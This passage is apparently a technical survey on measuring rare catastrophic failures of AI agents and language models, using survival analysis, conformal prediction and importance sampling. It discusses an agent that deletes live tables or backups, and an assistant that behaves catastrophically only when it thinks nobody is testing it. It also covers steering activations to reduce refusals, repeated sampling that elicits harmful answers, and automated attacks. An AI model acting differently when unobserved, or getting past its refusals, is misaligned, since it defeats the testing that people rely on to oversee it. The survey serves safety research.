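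*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) also uses mentors, but makes the agent itself averse to novelty. The agent's real rewards always lie between 0 and 1, but it initially assigns some probability to a very large loss. After a long period of good rewards, it avoids trying anything new because that could improve its rewards only slightly and might bring the large loss. A mentor takes over whenever the agent's expected reward falls below a fixed level. Mentors also take over for periods that start at random, with a probability that falls from 10% at step 1,000 to 1% at step 1,000,000.

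Ebtekar and Cohen prove that this agent eventually does about as well as the best of its mentors at almost every step. They also prove that, when acting on its own, it never causes a simple event before a mentor has caused it, where "simple" means that a short computer program could recognise the event. "A production table has been deleted" would probably qualify. But once a mentor has deleted a scratch table, the guarantee no longer covers that event, and "a table that the company still needs has been deleted" may be too complicated to be covered. The agent is a mathematical ideal that no computer could run exactly.

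### Learning from labels of "safe" and "unsafe"

Researchers have also built learners that work in practice, mostly for simulated robots, using only labels of "safe" or "unsafe". These learners differ mainly in who supplies the label and what has to happen for the learner to receive an "unsafe" one.

In *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020) took the failure label from the simulator, which reported a failure whenever, for example, a robot arm toppled the block it was pushing or a four-legged robot fell over. A second network, called a *critic*, learned from these reports to estimate the probability that an action would lead to failure. The training deliberately raised the estimates for actions with little data behind them. Before each move, the robot drew up to 100 candidate actions, looking for one whose estimated risk was below a threshold.

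The critic learns what failure looks like only from failures, so Bharadhwaj and colleagues accept that some failures during training are unavoidable. Their method reduced the failure rate by up to 50% compared with earlier methods. Even when they set the permitted failure probability to zero, the robots failed quite a few times early on, while the critic was still inaccurate. The method guarantees, with high probability, an upper limit on the failure probability after each update. If they also tighten the threshold on a suitable schedule, the total number of failures grows no faster than the square root of the amount of training, so four times as much training at most doubles the limit. This guarantee is good enough when a failure means restarting a simulator, but it would be useless to a company that could lose its only production database in a single failure.

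Bennett and colleagues avoided failures in training by getting the labels from someone who can recognise danger without experiencing it. Between episodes, their algorithm, SABRE, asks a person or other "oracle" which actions were safe in situations it encountered, including actions it didn't take. The owner of a cleaning robot could look at a picture taken at the top of the stairs and label "move forward" as unsafe. SABRE keeps every safety rule that fits the labels so far and takes an action only if every one of these rules classifies it as safe. It then uses safe routes to seek out situations where the rules give different results, and asks about those.

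In a test with 7,000 short episodes, SABRE took no unsafe actions and needed labels for only about 0.2% of the combinations of situation and action it encountered. A standard learner that ignored safety took many unsafe actions and ended up with a similar reward. SABRE is guaranteed with certainty to take no unsafe actions, but only if the true safety rule is among those it considers and it starts with a policy known to be always safe. For a cleaning robot, that policy could be to stay still.

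Staying still isn't always safe, though. Wachi, Hashimoto and Hashimoto (2024), in *Long-Term Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback*, point out that even a racing driver has no safe action left at 100 km/h one metre from a brick wall. Their algorithm, LoBiSaRL, therefore checks that safe actions will remain available until the end of the episode. The environment labels each action safe or unsafe after the agent has taken it. They assume a cautious policy that keeps the situation from changing quickly, such as driving slowly at a constant speed, rather than a policy that is safe everywhere. They also assume that similar situations are about equally safe, and that the probability of a "safe" label follows a known kind of curve.

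Wachi and colleagues tested LoBiSaRL in 100 randomly generated grid worlds. It took no unsafe actions and earned 76% of the reward of an agent that ignored safety, which took 26.8 unsafe actions on average. A method that checked only the next step earned 86% of that agent's reward but took 3.3 unsafe actions on average. LoBiSaRL guarantees with high probability that the agent will stay safe throughout an episode. Early in training, when there are few labels, this guarantee depends mostly on the assumption that similar situations are about equally safe. The experiment doesn't test how well LoBiSaRL performs when its assumptions are wrong, because the researchers generated the grid worlds' safety rules from the same kind of curve that the algorithm assumed.

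### A warning system built from a few failures

*Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (Feldman, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) presents a more recent method that needs far fewer assumptions about what makes a situation unsafe. A person watches recordings or simulations of a robot at work and stops any run that becomes unsafe. The method stores the situation in which each unsafe run ended. Later, while the robot is working, the method raises an alarm if the current situation is too similar to a stored one.

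A statistical technique called *conformal prediction* determines how close a new situation must be to a stored failure to trigger an alarm. For each stored failure, the method calculates the distance to its nearest neighbour among the other failures, and sorts these distances. If the next failure comes from the same source as the stored ones, its distance is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. With 25 stored failures there are 26 possible places, so an alarm threshold at the 21st smallest distance catches the next failure with a probability of at least 21/26, or about 81%. This holds for any distance measure, although a poor one produces more false alarms.

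Feldman and colleagues tested a warning system on a simulated quadcopter that didn't know where the obstacles were and crashed in 52% of its demonstration flights. They built the system using 25 crashes and a permitted miss rate of 20%. In 50 new flights with the system, the quadcopter never crashed, although many flights ended in an alarm. The guarantee is weaker than this result because it allows up to 20% of the 52%, or about one flight in ten, to become unsafe without an alarm.

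With *N* observed failures, the permitted miss rate can't be below 1/(*N* + 1), which is 3.8% for 25 failures. To miss no more than one failure in a thousand, a developer would need to have seen 999. The guarantee also assumes that the robot's policy and working conditions stay the same, so it no longer holds when a developer retrains the model.

Without any failures, there is nothing to compare a new situation with. Feldman and colleagues suggest that if a large number of demonstrations contains no unsafe run, the policy is presumably safe enough without a warning system. That may be reasonable for a drone. But if a catastrophe is unacceptable even once in a million runs, the developer again needs three million clean runs, by the rule of three.

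### Where the information came from

The simulated trials show that a learner can stay within a limit it has never crossed, but none of the learners discovered the limit just from the absence of catastrophes. Bharadhwaj and colleagues' robots crossed it many times with little harm. SABRE learned about it from an oracle that could recognise an unsafe action before anyone took it, and Feldman and colleagues relied on a person watching runs that could fail harmlessly. LoBiSaRL avoided unsafe actions mainly because its designers had given it information about how safety varies from one situation to the next.

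The company with the ungated databases could use SABRE's approach. An engineer can label "delete the customer table" and thousands of other invented commands as unsafe without anyone running them. The agent would then learn the limit as the engineer sees it. But reviewers found that the two real DROP TABLE commands were authorised, so they would presumably have labelled both as safe. If the agents had picked their targets loosely, such labels would have taught them that this was acceptable.

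## Sampling when most failures stay unseen

Some failures do no harm in a test, so a developer can run a model many times and record when it fails. If the failures are rare, most runs will end without one. Studying only the runs that failed can make a model look far more dangerous than it is. *Survival analysis*, the branch of statistics that deals with time to failure, also uses the runs that ended without a failure.

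### Counting the runs that did not fail

Suppose a tester writes 100 prompts that ask a model to tidy a database, and samples up to 1,000 answers to each without executing any commands in them. The tester stops sampling a prompt at the first answer that contains a command to delete live data. Four prompts produce such an answer, at samples 200, 400, 600 and 800, and the other 96 produce none in 1,000 samples.

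The four failures took 500 samples on average, which suggests a failure probability of 1 in 500 per sample. But at that rate, about 86 of the 100 prompts would have failed within 1,000 samples. The mistake is to ignore the 96 censored observations, which account for most of the exposure. The total exposure is 96 × 1,000 + 200 + 400 + 600 + 800 = 98,000 samples, so the estimated hazard rate is

4 / 98,000 ≈ 4 in 100,000

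The estimate of 1 in 500 was some fifty times too high.

If *p* is the same for every sample, dividing failures by exposure gives the value of *p* that makes the record most likely. The probability that a prompt first fails at sample 200 is (1 − *p*)<sup>199</sup>*p*, and the probability that it never fails in 1,000 samples is (1 − *p*)<sup>1000</sup>. Multiplying these probabilities for all 100 prompts gives *p*<sup>4</sup>(1 − *p*)<sup>97,996</sup>, which is highest at *p* = 4/98,000. With no failures, the product reduces to the formula behind the rule of three. With only four failures, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 1 in 90,000 to 1 in 9,600.

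### The Kaplan–Meier curve

Kaplan and Meier showed in 1958 how to estimate survival without assuming a constant hazard rate. Their curve starts at 1. At each failure, the tester multiplies the curve's value by the share of prompts still being sampled that did not fail at that point. In the example, the curve falls to 99/100 at sample 200. The next three failures multiply it by 98/99, 97/98 and 96/97, so it ends at 0.96.

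This is the share of prompts that survived, because no prompt left the test early. The method becomes useful when some prompts do. Suppose the budget runs short at sample 500, when 98 prompts remain. The tester picks 48 of them at random and stops sampling them, and both later failures occur among the other 50. The curve now ends at 0.98 × 49/50 × 48/49 = 0.94, so the tester estimates that about 6% of prompts would fail within 1,000 samples. Counting the failures would still give 4%. Each of the 50 remaining prompts represents about two of the 98, so each late failure counts nearly double.

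The random choice is essential because if the tester had stopped the 48 prompts with the most worrying answers so far, the remaining 50 would have been unusually safe and the curve would have looked too good. *Independent censoring* means that prompts that leave the test are as likely to fail later as similar prompts that stay. A fixed limit of 1,000 samples meets this condition, but a monitor that stops runs because they look dangerous does not. Nobody can check the condition from the record alone, because nobody saw what the stopped runs would have done.

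### Why the hazard rate can seem to fall

The four failures could have come from 100 equally risky prompts or from a few fragile ones. Suppose that five prompts have a 1 in 621 chance of failure per sample and the other 95 never fail. On average, four of the five will fail within 1,000 samples, as in the example. At the start, the average hazard rate across all 100 prompts is about 1 in 12,400. After 1,000 samples, one fragile prompt remains among the 96 that haven't failed, and the average is about 1 in 60,000. The average hazard rate has fallen almost fivefold because fragile prompts failed and dropped out, even though no prompt became safer.

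If all the prompts are equally risky, about a third of them will fail within 10,000 samples, but if only five are fragile, no more than 5% will ever fail. The four failure times favour equal risk by only about 1.5 to 1, so they hardly help to decide between the two explanations.

A better test is to sample the four failed prompts again. A fragile prompt has an 80% chance of failing at least once in another 1,000 samples, while each prompt would have a 4% chance if all the prompts were equally risky.

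### Tests that use up the specimen

The tester can return to a failed prompt because a bad answer leaves the model unchanged, but engineers who test explosives can't reuse a charge. To find out how hard a blow it takes to set one off, they drop a weight on it from a chosen height. If the charge explodes, it is gone, and if it doesn't, the blow may have altered it. Each charge therefore shows only whether its threshold was above or below the one height tested.

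The *up-and-down method*, which Dixon and Mood described in 1948, pools the results of many charges. If a charge explodes, the engineers drop the weight on the next one from one step lower, and if it doesn't, from one step higher. The heights soon settle around the level at which half of the charges explode, so a few dozen charges can give a good estimate of that level.

The same charges provide little information about rare explosions. Suppose the thresholds average 50 cm, with a standard deviation of 5 cm. If they follow a normal distribution, one charge in a million explodes at a height of 26 cm. If they follow a logistic distribution, which has a similar shape but heavier tails, that height is 12 cm. At 45 cm, the two distributions predict explosions in 16% and 14% of drops, a difference that would take thousands of charges to detect.

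Early trials of cancer drugs also get one yes-or-no result from each patient, but they start at a low dose. In the common "3+3" design, doctors give a dose to three patients and raise it for the next three if none has a severe reaction. If one does, they give the same dose to three more, and raise it only if none of those reacts. They stop raising the dose after two severe reactions at the same dose. Each patient has their own limit, so doctors can learn from one patient's reaction before they harm many others. But a dose that causes severe reactions in 30% of patients still has a 49% chance of passing, and such a small trial gives almost no information about a reaction that affects one patient in 10,000.

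Copies of an AI agent could be tested in the same way as the charges. The company with the ungated databases might give a copy a task in which eight harmless repairs fail, and see whether it then deletes a table. If it does, the next copy would face seven failed repairs. If it doesn't, the next copy would face nine. The company could also restore a copy to its original state and test it again at every level, which an engineer can't do with a charge.

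Such a test is useful only if the deletion does no real damage and the copy acts as the agent would in ordinary use. Anthropic's simulated incidents showed that the second condition may not hold. The method also assumes that more stress brings more risk. A harder blow is at least as likely to set off an explosive charge, but an agent might become more careful after nine failed repairs than after seven.

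Copies of one model also share its weaknesses, whereas each charge has its own threshold. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has released data in which agents attempt the same tasks several times. Zhao (2026) reports in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that Nguyen and Fithian found 83% of these sets of attempts were either all successes or all failures. If the attempts had been independent, about 60% would have been. Running more copies on the same tasks therefore cannot replace testing on more tasks.

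### A safety bound for each prompt

If some prompts produce unsafe answers more readily than others, a developer may want to know how soon a particular prompt will produce one. In *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025) define a prompt's *time-to-unsafe-sampling* as the number of answers a model generates up to and including the first unsafe one. They want to give each prompt a lower bound on this number, with the bounds correct for at least, say, 90% of new prompts. A bound of 300 means the first unsafe answer should come no earlier than the 300th.

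They first sample 500 answers to each of a large set of training prompts, then train a second model to predict from a prompt's text how often its answers will be unsafe. Each predicted rate implies a bound on how many answers can be sampled with a given chance that all of them are safe. If one answer in 1,000 is unsafe, there is a 90% chance that about 105 samples will all be safe, so the 90% bound is about 105.

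The predictions may be wrong, so Davidov and colleagues check them on other prompts. Testing a bound of 300 can take 300 samples, and stopping after 200 safe answers would not show whether the bound holds. They therefore select prompts at random, giving each selected prompt a budget large enough to test any bound they are likely to choose for it and the rest no budget. To make the best use of a limited total, they make a prompt's chance of selection inversely proportional to the square root of the budget it needs, up to a maximum of 1. A prompt that needs four times as many samples is thus half as likely to be selected.

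Prompts with long budgets are then underrepresented among those tested, and *inverse-censoring weights* correct for this. A tested prompt that had a one-in-four chance of selection counts as four prompts. Suppose 400 of 1,000 prompts were certain to be selected and the other 600 had a one-in-four chance. The tester samples all of the first group, of which 20 fail before their bounds, and 150 of the second, of which 15 do. The weighted failure rate is (20 + 4 × 15)/1,000 = 8%, whereas the unweighted rate among the 550 tested prompts is 6.4%.

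In the last step, *calibration*, Davidov and colleagues adjust all the bounds together and choose the least cautious setting that keeps the weighted failure rate within 10%. After that, a new prompt requires only one query to the trained model and no further sampling.

### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee holds for any language model, however poor the predictions are, although poor predictions make the bounds less informative. It has a margin of error. If *n* is the number of calibration prompts, *γ* the largest weight and *δ* the accepted chance of an unlucky calibration set, the share of new prompts that meet their bounds is at least

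90% − √[(2*γ*<sup>2</sup> + 5) ln(1/*δ*) / *n*]

Davidov and colleagues tested the method on RealToxicityPrompts, a set of 99,442 sentences. They gave the first half of each sentence to Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model, and used an automated classifier to label the completions as toxic or not. The experiment took about 30 million completions. With average budgets from 10 to 1,200 samples per prompt, the calibrated bounds consistently held for close to 90% of the test prompts. The uncalibrated bounds were too cautious, and a simpler lottery that ignored how many samples each prompt needed gave unreliable bounds when the budget was small.

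The formal guarantee was weaker than this result. It comes to 85.6% with about 19,900 calibration prompts, a maximum weight of 2 and 95% confidence. The margin is a serious obstacle for catastrophic failures, because reducing it to one in 1,000 would take at least 21 million calibration prompts, even if every prompt were certain to be selected.

If a bound holds for 90% of prompts, the other 10% could still fail at the first answer. The 90% is an average over all prompts, so if a developer picks out the prompts with the highest bounds, fewer than 90% of them may meet those bounds. The 90% figure also holds only if new prompts come from the same source as the calibration prompts and the classifier's labels are right.

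The sampling budget must not depend on the model's outputs. Stopping at the first unsafe answer is fine, because the time to failure is then known. But if a tester abandons prompts whose first few answers look harmless and uses the remaining samples on more suspicious ones, the chance of a full test depends on the answers, and the weights set beforehand no longer correct for it.

A later method from the same research group can adjust the budget based on earlier tasks. Maor Lotan, Feldman and Romano (2026), in *How Efficient Is Your Agent?*, consider employees who use an agent on a stream of tasks and sometimes stop it before it succeeds. The employer can continue some of the stopped runs in a sandbox, an environment isolated from real systems, to find out how long success would have taken. The chance of continuing a run can depend on the results of earlier tasks, but not on what the current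 run's outcome would be. In tests that included software engineering tasks, the method's bounds were tighter than those from a simpler calibrated method, and their coverage was closer to the target.

A company could also continue stopped runs in a sandbox to look for harmful commands. If an employee had stopped an agent because it seemed about to delete something, the company might be able to observe whether it would have done so, instead of having to assume an answer. This works only if the agent behaves in the sandbox as it would have outside it.

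### Do agents have a half-life?

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied survival analysis to a different kind of failure, an agent's failure to complete a task. METR had given agents 170 tasks, mostly in software, and measured each task's length by how long it took people. Ord proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task's length. If so, the agent has a *half-life*, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and doubling a task's length squares the chance of success. One possible reason is that a long task consists of many small ones, and an agent that fails any of them fails the whole task.

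On this model, an agent should succeed 80% of the time on tasks about a third as long as its half-life. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then the best agent in the data, had a half-life of 59 minutes, which predicts 80% success on 19-minute tasks. METR estimated 15 minutes. By the same calculation, Claude would succeed 99% of the time only on tasks shorter than a minute.

Ord withdrew the hypothesis in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. A new fit to METR's data used the *Weibull* curve, in which the chance of surviving to time *t* is exp[−(*t*/*λ*)<sup>*k*</sup>]. The hazard rate is constant if *k* is 1, falls if *k* is lower and rises if it is higher. Every model had a *k* below 1, typically around 0.6, and people had a *k* of about 0.37. But METR's own curve, the log-logistic, fitted the data about as well, and the task length that gives 99% success differs by a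 factor of 20 between the two curves.

The falling hazard rate could result from mixing, as in the example of the 100 prompts. Ord raised this possibility in 2025, and Zhao proves that a curve like METR's, unless it is too steep, could come entirely from tasks that each have a constant hazard rate. METR's measure of task length may also distort the curve. According to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), METR typically has people make about four attempts at each task and averages the times of the successful ones. If someone gives up after eight hours, that attempt is a censored observation, and leaving it out probably makes hard tasks look shorter than they are.

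Repeated attempts can help separate the explanations. If each task has its own constant hazard rate, completing a one-hour task twice is as likely as completing a similar two-hour task once. If the hazard rate rises during a task, success on both short runs is more likely than success on the long one. Zhao found evidence of this rise for all five leading models that could be tested in METR's older data, and for three of five in the newer data. But when Zhao kept only the newer tasks for which METR had timed people, he found no clear rise for any of ten leading models.

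Even where the evidence is clear, it depends on assuming that the first hour of a two-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task. Zhao tested a version of this assumption with chains of simple calculations. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the chain ended there. When the same chain continued to 48 steps, the model got those 24 right in only 573. A second model showed a larger drop. So we can't tell from METR's data whether agents become more error-prone as they work or longer tasks are harder from the start.

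Recording each step gives a more direct answer. If the hazard rate were constant in the 48-step runs, the chance of getting all 48 steps right would be the square of the chance of getting the first 24 right. The actual chance was about 50 percentage points lower than that on average, so the hazard rate must have risen for at least some of the chains.

### Agents that were asked to wait

In *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026) measured the hazard rate at each step of a version of the marshmallow test, a psychology experiment on delayed rewards. At each of 20 steps, an agent could take one marshmallow and end the run, or keep waiting for two at the end. They ran eight models a total of 84,540 times, under 64 combinations of conditions. The agents took the single marshmallow in 14,025 runs, or about one in six.

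Kaplan–Meier curves showed a low, nearly constant hazard rate for GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, mostly early failures for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek 3.1, and both an early and a late peak for Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral Small. The early failures may partly reflect the mix of conditions across runs. For instance, telling an agent to act as a child rather than an adult multiplied its odds of taking the marshmallow at any given step by 8.65. But mixing runs with constant hazard rates can only make the overall rate fall over time, so the late peaks suggest that the hazard rate rose during some runs.

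Bogdanov and colleagues counted runs that reached step 20 as censored, although by then the agents had earned the second marshmallow and could no longer fail. This doesn't distort the curves, because every such run ended at the same point. *Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025) uses a similar approach for conversations, counting the rounds of adversarial questions before a model first gives a wrong answer.

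### From ordinary failures to catastrophic ones

Ordinary failures are common enough to test the statistical methods on. Studying them has also shown that a hazard rate measured on short tasks can be wrong for long ones, which could affect estimates of catastrophic risk. For example, an agent that never deletes live data in 20-step tests may still do so at step 15 of a 200-step task.

Task failures are a poor guide to how often catastrophes happen, because failing a task is different from causing damage. An agent that stops and asks for help fails a test like METR's but does no harm. An agent that updates a database but deletes the backups could pass, if the scoring program checks only the update. Training an agent to be more persistent might make ordinary failures rarer and catastrophic ones more common, by giving it more opportunities to try something drastic. The deletion commands in the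 100-prompt example are more relevant evidence, since each would have been harmful if someone had executed it on a live database.

Extrapolating from ordinary failures to very rare ones can also give absurd results. Suppose an agent completes half of all one-hour tasks. With a constant hazard rate, its failure probability would fall to one in a million only on tasks that take a person five thousandths of a second. With a Weibull curve and a *k* of 0.6, the tasks would have to take less than a millionth of a second. No such tasks exist, so neither curve can be used to identify tasks that this agent would complete that reliably.

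## Making rare failures frequent in the laboratory

When a failure is too rare to estimate by extrapolating from ordinary failures, a tester can sometimes make it common. The tester samples from a version of the system that fails more often, then works out how often the original would have failed in the same ways. This requires a known relation between the two versions, which language models provide because they assign a probability to every answer they could give.

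### Importance sampling

Suppose a model answers a certain request harmfully once in 10,000 times. A tester who samples 500 answers has about a 95% chance of seeing no harmful ones. In that case, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.6% for the rate of harmful answers, which is 60 times the true rate.

*Importance sampling* draws the answers from a different model, the *proposal*, and gives each answer *x* a weight

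*w*(*x*) = *p*(*x*) / *q*(*x*)

where *p*(*x*) is the probability that the original model gives that answer and *q*(*x*) is the probability that the proposal does. The estimated failure probability is the sum of the weights of the harmful answers, divided by the number of samples:

(1/*n*) Σ *w*(*x*<sub>*i*</sub>) *h*(*x*<sub>*i*</sub>)

Here *h* is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for any other. If 20% of the proposal's answers are harmful, 500 samples contain about 100 harmful answers. Their average weight is 0.0001/0.2 = 0.0005, so the estimate is 100 × 0.0005/500, or 1 in 10,000. If all 100 weights were equal, the typical error would be about 9%, and ordinary sampling would need 1.25 million answers to reach the same accuracy.

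Real weights vary, so the estimate from a single test can be badly wrong without any visible sign, even though the average over all possible tests is exactly right. Suppose half of the original model's failures are of a second kind, which the proposal produces only once in a million answers. A test of 500 samples will almost certainly miss this kind, and its estimate will be half the true failure rate, even though the test includes 100 harmful answers. About one test in 2,000 will include a failure of the second kind, and that answer's weight of 50 will make the estimate about a thousand times too high.

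A good proposal therefore fails often and otherwise resembles the original. The ideal one would give only harmful answers, in the same proportions as the original does. Every weight would then equal the failure probability, so a single sample would reveal it. But the tester could build this proposal only if they already knew all the original's harmful answers and their probabilities.

### Unsafe versions of a safe model

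In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) showed that a model can answer a harmful request safely once and still answer it harmfully when sampled many times. They gave five open models 313 harmful requests, without the special wording that people use to get round safeguards, and had another model judge the answers. When Llama-3.1-8B gave one answer to each request, choosing the most probable token at every step, it answered 1.6% of them harmfully. When it gave 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each, 74% of the requests received at least one harmful answer. The share rose from 1.0% to 27.1% for Phi-4 and from 0.3% to 17.9% for Olmo-3-7B.

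The *elicitation probability* of a request is the probability that one sampled answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. If this probability is 1 in 10,000, a single answer will almost always look safe, but there is a 63% chance of at least one harmful answer in 10,000 samples. Small tests can also rank models wrongly. Llama-3.1-8B answered fewer requests harmfully than Qwen2.5-7B when each model gave few answers, but more when each gave 1,000.

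Some of the 74% could be mistakes by the judge. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would find a "harmful" answer to 63% of the requests even for a perfectly safe model. But when it judged Olmo-3-7B, it found harmful answers to only 17.9% of the requests. Unless the judge makes mistakes more often with Llama than with Olmo, false alarms can't account for most of Llama's result.

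To build their proposals, Angell and colleagues altered each model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer, so that it refused less often. A stronger alteration produces more harmful answers but makes the model less like the original, so the weights vary more. They had two ways to limit this variation. One was to blend the altered model's probabilities for each token with the original's, which also ensured that any answer the original could give remained possible. The other was to use the altered model for only the first part of an answer and let the original finish it. The tokens the original adds don't change the weight, because they have the same probability under the proposal and the original model. They chose the best combination for each model with an automated search on a tenth of the requests.

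With 1,000 samples per request, the estimates mostly agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples. Overall, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling. The method also worked for flattery and invented facts, and saved more samples on flattery, which was rarer. These savings are useful but far smaller than the 2,500-fold saving in the idealised example with equal weights.

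The comparison leaves out requests that received no harmful answer in 10,000 ordinary samples, so it doesn't test the smallest estimates. For one request, the method estimated Phi-4's elicitation probability at 5 in a trillion. Anyone checking this by ordinary sampling would need 200 billion answers to expect a single harmful one. If the proposal had missed the main way Phi-4 fails on that request, the estimate might not have shown it.

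Even an accurate estimate of the elicitation probability applies to only one wording of a request. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, rephrase 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the models. The rewording often changed the probability by several orders of magnitude. For a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Llama-3.1-8B's probability rose from about 1 in 8 million to 28% with the worst of the 25 rewordings. Even if the other 24 were perfectly safe, a user who picked one of the 26 wordings at random would have a 1% chance of getting a harmful answer, about 80,000 times the estimate for the original wording. A developer therefore needs estimates for many requests and some way of generalising from them, such as the extreme-value forecasts that Angell and colleagues made.

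The method requires access to a model's internals, and the study covered single answers from models that don't reason before they reply. Angell and colleagues give a formula for longer conversations that multiplies the weights from all the turns, but these products could vary enormously between long agent runs. If each step's weight were equally likely to be 0.9 or 1.1, a set of 100-step runs would provide only as much information as about a third as many ordinary samples. With 1,000-step runs, it would take about 21,000 runs to match one ordinary sample.

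### Learning from weaker agents

A less-trained agent can also show where a better one might fail. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) studied a simulated humanoid trained to stand. After about 300,000 episodes of practice, it fell only once in 110,000 episodes, too rarely for the researchers to learn which starting positions were dangerous. Earlier versions of the agent had fallen much more often, so the researchers used those falls to train a network to predict the risk of each position. They then tested the finished agent mainly on the positions with the highest predicted risk.

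The search took a median of 33 episodes to find a fall, compared with 110,000 for random testing. In a driving simulator, it took 5 episodes to find a crash, compared with 1,000. The researchers calculated that the searches needed 3,100 and 198 times fewer episodes, respectively.

Estimating the failure rate is harder than finding one failure, because the tests must cover every important way of failing. Uesato and colleagues used importance sampling, weighting starting positions instead of answers. If they tested a position ten times as often as it would normally arise, each failure there counted as a tenth of a failure. To estimate the true rate within a factor of three 95% of the time, they needed 15,000 episodes for the humanoid instead of 510,000, a 34-fold reduction. For driving, the reduction was 14-fold.

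The same technique can distinguish between systems whose test records look identical. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of the humanoid agent. In ordinary random testing, 36 of them never fell, so there was no basis for choosing among those 36. The version chosen using guided tests was more than three times as reliable as the one random testing would be expected to select.

All this depends on the weaker and stronger agents failing in similar places. If every predicted risk were a hundred times too high, the tester would still choose the same positions. Getting the relative risks wrong is more serious. One humanoid agent had learned to cope with every starting position that had made it fall in training, but it could still fall from others, which replaying its old failures would never have revealed.

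The assumption seems more doubtful for AI agents that acquire new abilities. A weak database agent might delete the wrong table because it confuses two similar names. A stronger agent might never confuse the names but might delete the backups to free disk space, which the weaker agent would not have known how to do. Tests based on the weaker agent's failures would include many similar table names but might include no backups.

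### Approaching a failure in stages

*Subset simulation*, which Au and Beck introduced in 2001 and engineers use to study structures, splits a rare event into a series of more common ones. Suppose an engineer wants the probability that a random load bends a beam by more than 50 mm. The engineer simulates 20,000 loads and finds that the worst tenth bend the beam by at least 20 mm. Starting from those loads, the engineer makes small random changes and rejects any that reduce the bending below 20 mm, until there are 20,000 new loads. The worst tenth of these might bend the beam by at least 29 mm, and so on. If the fifth round reaches 50 mm, the probability is

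(1/10)<sup>5</sup> = 1 in 100,000

This takes about 100,000 simulations. Ordinary sampling would need about 10 million to reach an accuracy of 10%.

The method needs a graded measure, such as bending. If the only measure were whether a load caused a break, all 20,000 loads in the first round would have the same result, "not broken", and there would be no worst tenth to start from. Uesato and colleagues gave this as their reason for not using the method. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026), Dorman, Gillman and colleagues applied related techniques to a small model that writes children's stories. They looked for stories that were unusually hard to read. Readability can be scored with a numerical index, so it can guide the search.

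In *SCARCE*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) try to learn the missing measure from examples. Their method compares a neural network's internal representations of labelled failures and normal cases, then scores each new case by how close it is to the failures. Subset simulation uses this score in place of bending. In a test on distorted images of handwritten digits, a classifier misread about 4 in 1,000. The best versions of the method came within 0.3% of the true average rate, while an existing form of subset simulation with a hand-designed score estimated almost 10 in 1,000.

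Wang and colleagues also estimated how often users of Llama-3.1-8B would get unsafe answers from it. Automated attacks succeeded 5–25% of the time, depending on the turn of the conversation. The researchers assumed that between one in 1,000 and one in ten users was an attacker, and that other users would get unsafe answers negligibly often. The estimates differed from the reference figures by 2.6% on average, although the reference figures were uncertain by about 28%.

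This is weaker evidence than it appears, because the unsafe answers were rare only after their frequency was multiplied by the assumed share of attackers. The method had thousands of attack records to learn from, so the result doesn't show that it could measure an attack that succeeds once in 100,000 attempts. It also needed new labelled examples for a second style of attack, and recalibrating with them reduced its error from about 42% to 2.9%. Nobody can supply such examples for a catastrophe that has never occurred, even in a test.

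Under SCARCE's assumptions, there is at least a 95% chance that its estimate is no more than 20 times too high. This mathematical guarantee does not limit the size of underestimates, which are the more dangerous kind of error.

### Estimating a failure that nobody has found

The Alignment Research Center, which studies the theory of AI safety, has looked for methods that need no examples of failure. Its paper *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* considers an AI engineering assistant that would propose something catastrophic if it were sure nobody was testing it. If it mistook a test for real use only once in a trillion times, testers would never see this happen. But a harmless assistant would be far less likely to propose a working doomsday device by accident, so even rough estimates of the two probabilities could be enough to tell the assistants apart.

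A researcher can know the probability of an output without finding an input that produces it. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) gives the example of SHA-256, a standard function that turns any input into a string of 256 zeros and ones. No computer could find an input that produces a chosen string, but the outputs behave as if they were random, so the probability of that string is about 1 in 2<sup>256</sup>. The Center hopes to reason about neural networks in a similar way. If a catastrophe required 20 internal features to be active together, and each was active 1% of the time, the estimate would be (1/100)<sup>20</sup>, or 10<sup>−40</sup>.

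That calculation treats the features as independent, an assumption Butler and Finelli warned against for backup programs. If the 20 features always occurred together, the true probability would be 1%. The Center illustrates the danger with a network that computes a complicated yes-or-no answer twice and checks whether the two answers match. They always do, but a method that models one layer at a time and does not account for the connection between the two answers would estimate a 50% chance that they match.

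Wu and Hilton tested several methods on language models with one, two or four layers. The "failure" was a harmless event in which a particular token became the model's top prediction for a random input. They ran each model on 4.3 billion inputs to find the true probabilities, and chose tokens with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Each method was then limited to 65,536 runs.

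Importance sampling, which searched for inputs that favoured the chosen token, gave the best results. The best method without such a search split each recorded internal state into two parts and combined every first part with every second part. This turned 65,536 states into 4.3 billion artificial ones, but again assumed that the parts were independent. This method did better than ordinary sampling.

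Before comparing the methods, Wu and Hilton adjusted all the estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, partly because many estimates were zero. Parulekar and Liu (2026) object in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that a real tester wouldn't know the true probabilities. Without the adjustment, importance sampling often estimated the probability of the rarest tokens as zero because it had found no input that produced them. The recombination method avoided zeros but tended to overestimate.

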